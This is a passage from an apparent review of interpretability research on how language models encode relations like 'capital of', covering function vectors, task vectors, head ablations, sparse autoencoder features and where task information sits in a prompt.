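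In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered general behaviours, not relations, using vectors that average the activation differences between contrasting examples. Steering worked better when those differences pointed in similar directions, and they conclude that it is unreliable when the model doesn't represent the behaviour as one coherent direction. An experimenter could check this for "capital of" before steering, by computing a difference for each country and measuring how similar their directions are. Poor agreement would suggest that the relation has no single direction. If the differences agree but steering still fails, the layer or strength may be wrong.

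Moving the final token's whole state between two complete questions seems to work more often. Variengien and Winsor found that this reached at least 70% of the normal probability in 98 of 106 combinations, while task vectors reached 75% of normal accuracy in only 54% of the combinations in the table. The comparison is rough, because the models and tasks differ and Variengien and Winsor excluded tasks that a model did badly on. But a task vector is also moved from a prompt full of examples into a bare one, and the format results suggest that this change alone could cause failures. A failed function vector or task vector is therefore weak evidence that the final token lacks the relation.

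### Which kinds of sameness hold up

The best-supported claim is that the code for a relation stays the same when the subject changes. Transplanting the code for "capital of" between prompts about different countries succeeds in most attempts, in several model families and with both word orders. The codes resemble one another, and transplanting them changes the output. The code is plausibly also the same across wordings, though fewer experiments test this directly. Much of it seems to be shared across languages, but the best evidence concerns translation and emotion classification, and the shared part may be only a general version of the task.

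Evidence for a single code is weaker when the prompt changes from examples to instructions, or from an open question to multiple choice, because the dominant heads or the directions of their vectors change. Across unrelated models, the evidence shows only that many have some usable vector for a relation, and researchers have to find the right settings for each model separately.

The format result may not apply to "capital of", since Opiełka and colleagues didn't test any factual relation of that kind. To test it, one could take the final token's vector from "The capital of Japan is" and put it into a multiple-choice question about Australia's largest city, with Sydney and Canberra among the options. If the model chose the letter for Canberra, the same vector would set the relation in both formats. If it didn't, one could then try a vector from another multiple-choice question, to check that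 a transplant can work in that format at all.

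## How many heads, directions and tokens carry the code?

Researchers often call the code for a relation such as "capital of" compact, which can mean several things. It can mean that adding the outputs of a few attention heads to the final token is enough to make the model name capitals. It can mean that the model would stop naming capitals without those particular heads. It can also mean that the code is a single direction in the final token's vector that works for every country.

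These claims are independent. If a model had two sets of ten heads that each supplied the relation "capital of", either set would be sufficient and neither would be necessary. Even if ten heads were both sufficient and necessary, they could still write ten different directions, with later layers responding to each one separately.

### Are a few heads enough?

In some models, a few heads can be enough. The summed outputs of ten of GPT-J's 448 heads formed a function vector that made the model name capitals. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) uses 20 heads for versions of Llama 2 and Pythia that have 1,024 each, and notes that the number grows roughly in proportion to a model's total. That is about 2% of the heads in each case. But Da Silva and colleagues found that a capitals vector had no effect in Mistral-7B until it was built from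 128 heads.

The causal search behind function vectors selects heads that raise the probability of the right answer, which makes it less surprising that the sum of their outputs produces right answers. The search is also slow, since testing 448 heads on 25 prompts for each of 18 tasks takes about 200,000 runs of GPT-J.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, selected heads without this search. They averaged how strongly a head attends from one vocabulary word to another, and used the averages to predict what the head would add to a vector. The rest of the head's output reflects the particular prompt:

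deviation = head's actual output − output predicted from its average attention

A head has a small deviation if it treats "Tokyo" the same way in every text, and a large one if it attends to "Tokyo" because it is the answer in a worked example. Adler and colleagues picked the heads with the largest deviations on a task and added those deviations to a new prompt. They report that this transferred the task with accuracy "comparable" to that of causal selection, using a single forward pass.

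This is useful evidence that a few heads suffice, because the selection doesn't depend on whether a head helps the model answer correctly. The two methods may still choose different heads, in which case several small sets would each be enough and no single set would be likely to be necessary. Some overlap is likely, though, because heads that earlier work had linked to learning from examples also rank high by average deviation on ordinary text.

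Those experiments all use worked examples. For facts stated in sentences, the best evidence on individual heads comes from the probes by Popovič and Färber. They gave each model a sentence with both names blanked out, such as one about a bridge that crosses a river, and had it rewrite the sentence with the names filled in. They then trained probes to identify the relation from what each head added just before the second name, and others to identify it from the full state after attention.

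| Model | Full state, 5 relations | Separate heads, 5 relations | Separate heads, 16 relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83.7% | 90.3% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86.6% | 91.1% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.8% | 91.1% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.1% | 89.7% | 66.8% |

*Probe performance, from Popovič and Färber. The first two columns give accuracy. The last gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.*

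Probes identified the relation better in every model when given each head's output separately. But each probe could use the 3,000 most informative numbers for each relation, which may come from many heads, so these scores don't show that a few heads are enough.

The spread also differs between relations. With 16 relations to choose from, the F1 score in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for a star's constellation. Popovič and Färber counted how many heads accounted for 95% of a probe's evidence, and found that probes were more precise for relations where this took fewer heads. Precision also tended to be higher for relations whose example sentences used similar words. These are correlations, and Popovič and Färber say they can't yet separate the explanations.

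A relation that is easy to recognize isn't necessarily easy to transplant. The probes identified the constellation relation almost perfectly, but in Wang, Whyte and Xu's experiments it was one of the relations that transplanted noticeably less well into subject-only prompts. The probing and transplant experiments used different models and prompts, but the contrast is another reason not to treat a probe's score as a measure of how well a code works.

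### Does the model need those heads?

Yin and Steinhardt found that removing a model's top function-vector heads makes it do much worse with worked examples. In the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, these heads mattered about as much as induction heads, and the gap between the two grew with model size.

This is good evidence that models need the group of heads, but it doesn't show that they need any particular head in it. The accuracy a model keeps after the removal must come from outside the group.

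Removing a group of heads can also give a misleading result when its members work against one another. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had four examples such as "3,5,A" and "1,2,B", followed by two numbers for the model to label. A hidden rule might be that A means the sum is greater than 7. One set of rules used comparisons like this, and the other used divisibility.

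Wang first looked for heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the examples' labels. To find whether each head supported or opposed the right label, Wang changed the rule while keeping the query fixed, and measured how much of the resulting change in the output went through that head. Across the six combinations of model and rule type, 54 heads supported the right label ("writers") and 27 opposed it ("cancellers"), counting a head twice if it appeared for both rule types. Wang then set each group's outputs to zero on 500 new prompts.

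| Model and rules | Intact | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, comparison | 54.6% | 49.4% | 61.4% | 57.6% |
| 1B, comparison | 57.6% | 41.6% | 60.0% | 45.6% |
| 1.4B, comparison | 60.8% | 53.6% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| 410M, divisibility | 55.6% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| 1B, divisibility | 54.6% | 31.2% | 58.2% | 38.6% |
| 1.4B, divisibility | 56.2% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 50.4% |

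*Accuracy in choosing between two labels, from Wang.*

Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 points. In the smallest model, on the comparison rules, removing the writers lowered the right label's lead in log probability by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing all 14 heads together changed the lead by almost nothing, so an experimenter who ran only that test might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use them.

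However, these models could barely do the task. If Wang drew the rules and number pairs at random, always giving the more common label would score about 61% on the comparison rules and 71% on the divisibility rules, and no intact model beat those scores. When Wang replaced both groups' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, accuracy rose in all six settings. So the selected heads as a whole helped the models little on these tasks, and the results may not carry over to tasks that a model does well.

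Wang also removed the same heads from the 410-million-parameter model on more familiar tasks. On country-to-capital prompts, removing writers lowered the right capital's score, and removing cancellers raised it slightly, by 0.14 or 0.23 depending on which rules Wang had used to find them. On antonyms, removing the cancellers found with the comparison rules lowered the right answer's score by 1.56, so a head's role depends on the task.

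Wang chose heads differently from Todd and colleagues, so these may not be the heads that make up a function vector. The usual method ranks heads by how much they raise the right answer's probability, which would tend to leave out cancelling heads. A function vector may therefore be a cleaner signal than the one the model itself produces.

### Is the code a single direction?

If adding one vector makes a model name capitals, a single direction is enough to induce the relation. But that direction may not be the best one, or the one the model normally uses.

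Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, tested whether training could improve on the extracted vectors. They started from a function vector, added it to prompts containing only the first word of a pair, and adjusted its numbers to make the second word more likely. The model's own weights stayed fixed. The training objective was

loss = prediction error on the second word + λ × length of the vector

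where λ is a constant that sets how strongly the training discourages long vectors. About 20 word pairs per relation could be enough. For simple relations such as country-to-capital, Kang and colleagues used 70% of the pairs to extract the vector, 10% to tune it and the remaining 20% to test it. They report that the tuned vectors completed word pairs better than the originals, in both small and large models. The four models ranged from GPT-2 Medium to Llama-3.1-8B.

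The extracted vectors are therefore imperfect. Averaging a head's outputs over many prompts keeps whatever those prompts share, including their format, and summing only ten heads omits what the other heads contribute. So when a function vector scores poorly, the relation may still have a good direction that the extraction missed.

The tuned vector may not be closer to the model's own code, though, because training favours any direction that produces the right words, even one that never occurs in an ordinary run. Kang and colleagues have some evidence against this worry, since their tuned vectors were easier to decode into words for the relation and agreed better with people's judgements of which relations are similar. Starting the same training from a random vector would be a useful comparison. If it worked equally well, many directions could induce a relation, and there would be less reason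 to think the extracted one is special.

Tuned vectors can also be added together. To complete the analogy "nose is to scent as antenna is to what?", Kang and colleagues measured how well each of 118 relation vectors led the model from "nose" to "scent", weighted the vectors by the results, and added their sum to a prompt with "antenna". This method improved performance on difficult analogies, so a mixture of vectors can apparently approximate a relation that has no vector of its own.

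Even relations that have their own vector may be mixtures. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) splits task vectors into parts, mainly in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 1. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each has a recognizable meaning.

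Applying the autoencoder directly to a task vector didn't work well. It gave more than ten features on average, mostly unrelated to the task, and the rebuilt vector was less effective. One reason is that a task vector averages over many prompts, while the autoencoder learned from individual states. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore optimized the mixture for the task itself:

1. Start with the autoencoder's weights for the features in the task vector.
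2. Add up the weighted features and insert the sum into prompts without examples.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the prediction error, with a penalty on their total size that pushes most of them to zero.

This removed 50 to 80% of the active features and kept the vector's effect on the prediction error. The remaining features included some that Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features. In ordinary text, such a feature is most active on the word just before the one that completes the task. The antonym feature, for example, is active on "and" in "hot and cold". In prompts with examples, about 90% of these features' activity was on the arrows.

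Adding just one of these features usually helped with one task and had little effect on unrelated ones, which supports the single-direction view for many tasks. Translation was an exception, because several translation tasks shared one general feature and needed another to specify the language. Laiyk and colleagues similarly found that their French vector also improved translation into other languages. If "capital of" were built the same way, one part might represent "a city in this country" and another might pick out the seat of government. That would fit the weak preference for capitals over other cities that GPT-J's capitals vector produced.

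The number of features depends on the dictionary and on how heavily the optimization penalizes extra features, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. Like the training by Kang and colleagues, this optimization finds mixtures that work, but the model may not use them in that form.

Kharlapenko and colleagues traced the connections between features across layers to see what produces the execution features. They found a second group, which they call task-detection features, that are active almost entirely on the examples' outputs, such as "cold" after "hot →". Disabling a task's detection features substantially reduced the activity of its execution features, even with attention patterns held fixed. Two tasks were exceptions, including the one that maps a person to their profession. This plausibly explains how the answers in the examples become an instruction at the arrow.

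A handful of features can start a task, but the whole computation involves many more. In the layers they studied, Kharlapenko and colleagues needed about 500 features to recover 60% of the model's performance, counting a feature separately for each kind of token. They had to disable several hundred to reduce performance by a similar amount. When they tested only the two layers around the task vector, 10 to 60 features were enough.

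Tasks that mix a mapping with its reverse pose a different problem for the single-direction view, because task vectors did badly on them in Llama-7B. Dong and colleagues suggest inserting several vectors, rather than one, into prompts with examples.

### How the examples add up

The heads that write a function vector assemble it from several places in the prompt. In "Japan → Tokyo, Egypt → Cairo, France →", the vector at the last arrow could be the sum of a contribution from each example, or it could depend on the two examples in a more complicated way.

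Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this mainly in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts with three, five or ten examples. They defined a function vector for each individual prompt, the sum of the selected heads' outputs at the final token. To isolate one example's part, they let the final token attend only to that example and the query, and recorded the resulting vector. They then fitted the full vector as a weighted sum:

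function vector ≈ w₁ × (part from example 1) + … + wₙ × (part from example n)

Each weight is a single number for one position in the prompt and is the same for every prompt in the batch. The fitted vectors were close to the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and the fit explained at least 87.5% of the variation. Adding a fitted vector to prompts without examples recovered most of the accuracy that the real vector gave.

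Part of this result follows from the architecture, because a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens. Examples of the same task should also produce similar parts, which makes a weighted sum easier to fit. It is less obvious that one weight per position would work across different heads and prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared the fit with a null hypothesis and concluded that the additive structure isn't trivial.

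The weights depend on both the position and the content of the examples. With ordinary examples, later ones get more attention, though the difference shrinks in longer prompts. Other prompts tested the effect of content by making two thirds of the examples ambiguous, such as "put → put", which fits both "past tense" and "copy the word". The heads attended more to the unambiguous examples. In one past-tense test with ten examples, the three unambiguous ones drew 32% of the attention given to examples when the examples couldn't exchange information, and 61% when each example could attend to earlier ones, as in an ordinary run.

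Wang, Wang and colleagues then asked whether the exchange of information helps by changing where the heads attend or by changing what they copy. They paired the attention patterns from two runs with the copied content from the same runs, in all four combinations, and measured how well each resulting vector worked. Changing the attention gave a larger and more consistent benefit than changing the content, which sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

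They also tested what directs this attention. When the final token's query came from a run with examples of an unrelated task, the heads' attention shifted towards the ambiguous examples. Replacing the query word instead mostly reduced the total attention to examples, except in tasks that change capitalization, where the query word itself helped the model choose between examples. In the other ambiguous tasks, the final token must already hold some information about the task before the function-vector heads finish collecting it. So the function vector is a late stage in building the code, and other heads probably supply the earlier part.

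The study therefore supports compactness only in the sense that a prompt's function vector is close to a sum of parts, one from each example. It doesn't test whether the model needs the heads, and it covers only prompts with worked examples.

### Where the code appears in the prompt

A model could also keep the relation at tokens other than the final one. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* compares token positions in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The prompts put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output. The researchers moved the vector at each formatting token, including "Q", "A", the line break and both colons, to the same token in a prompt without examples.

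In most tasks, only the vector at the colon just before the answer restored the task when transplanted. Vectors from the other formatting tokens had almost no effect. But a linear classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from nearly any of these tokens, even among tasks with similar vocabulary. Information about the task therefore persists through the prompt, but it is mainly at the point where the model is about to answer that it has a form that works when transplanted.

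Some usable information about the task exists earlier in the prompt, in a weaker form or in a place where the model doesn't normally use it. Moving a vector from "Q" to "Q" tests only its effect at that position, and the model still has to carry the task from there to the answer. In a follow-up experiment, moving the vector at the colon after "Q" directly to the colon before the answer partly restored the task.

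More examples made the vector at the colon before the answer more effective, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. The exceptions were two tasks that involve counting colours or fruit in a list of three words. On these, even with 32 examples, the transplanted vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave. The researchers suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, which it may not condense into one vector at one token. Recalling a capital is probably more like the tasks that worked, since the same set included country-to-capital, which didn't fail.

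When a prompt asked the model to perform different tasks on successive words, the vector at the colon supported only the first answer. Vectors for the later tasks appeared at the commas between answers, but transplanting a comma's vector didn't fully restore its task. The researchers think that the model spreads these later tasks over the colon and the commas. A model asked for France's capital and then its currency may therefore need a new relation code before the second answer.
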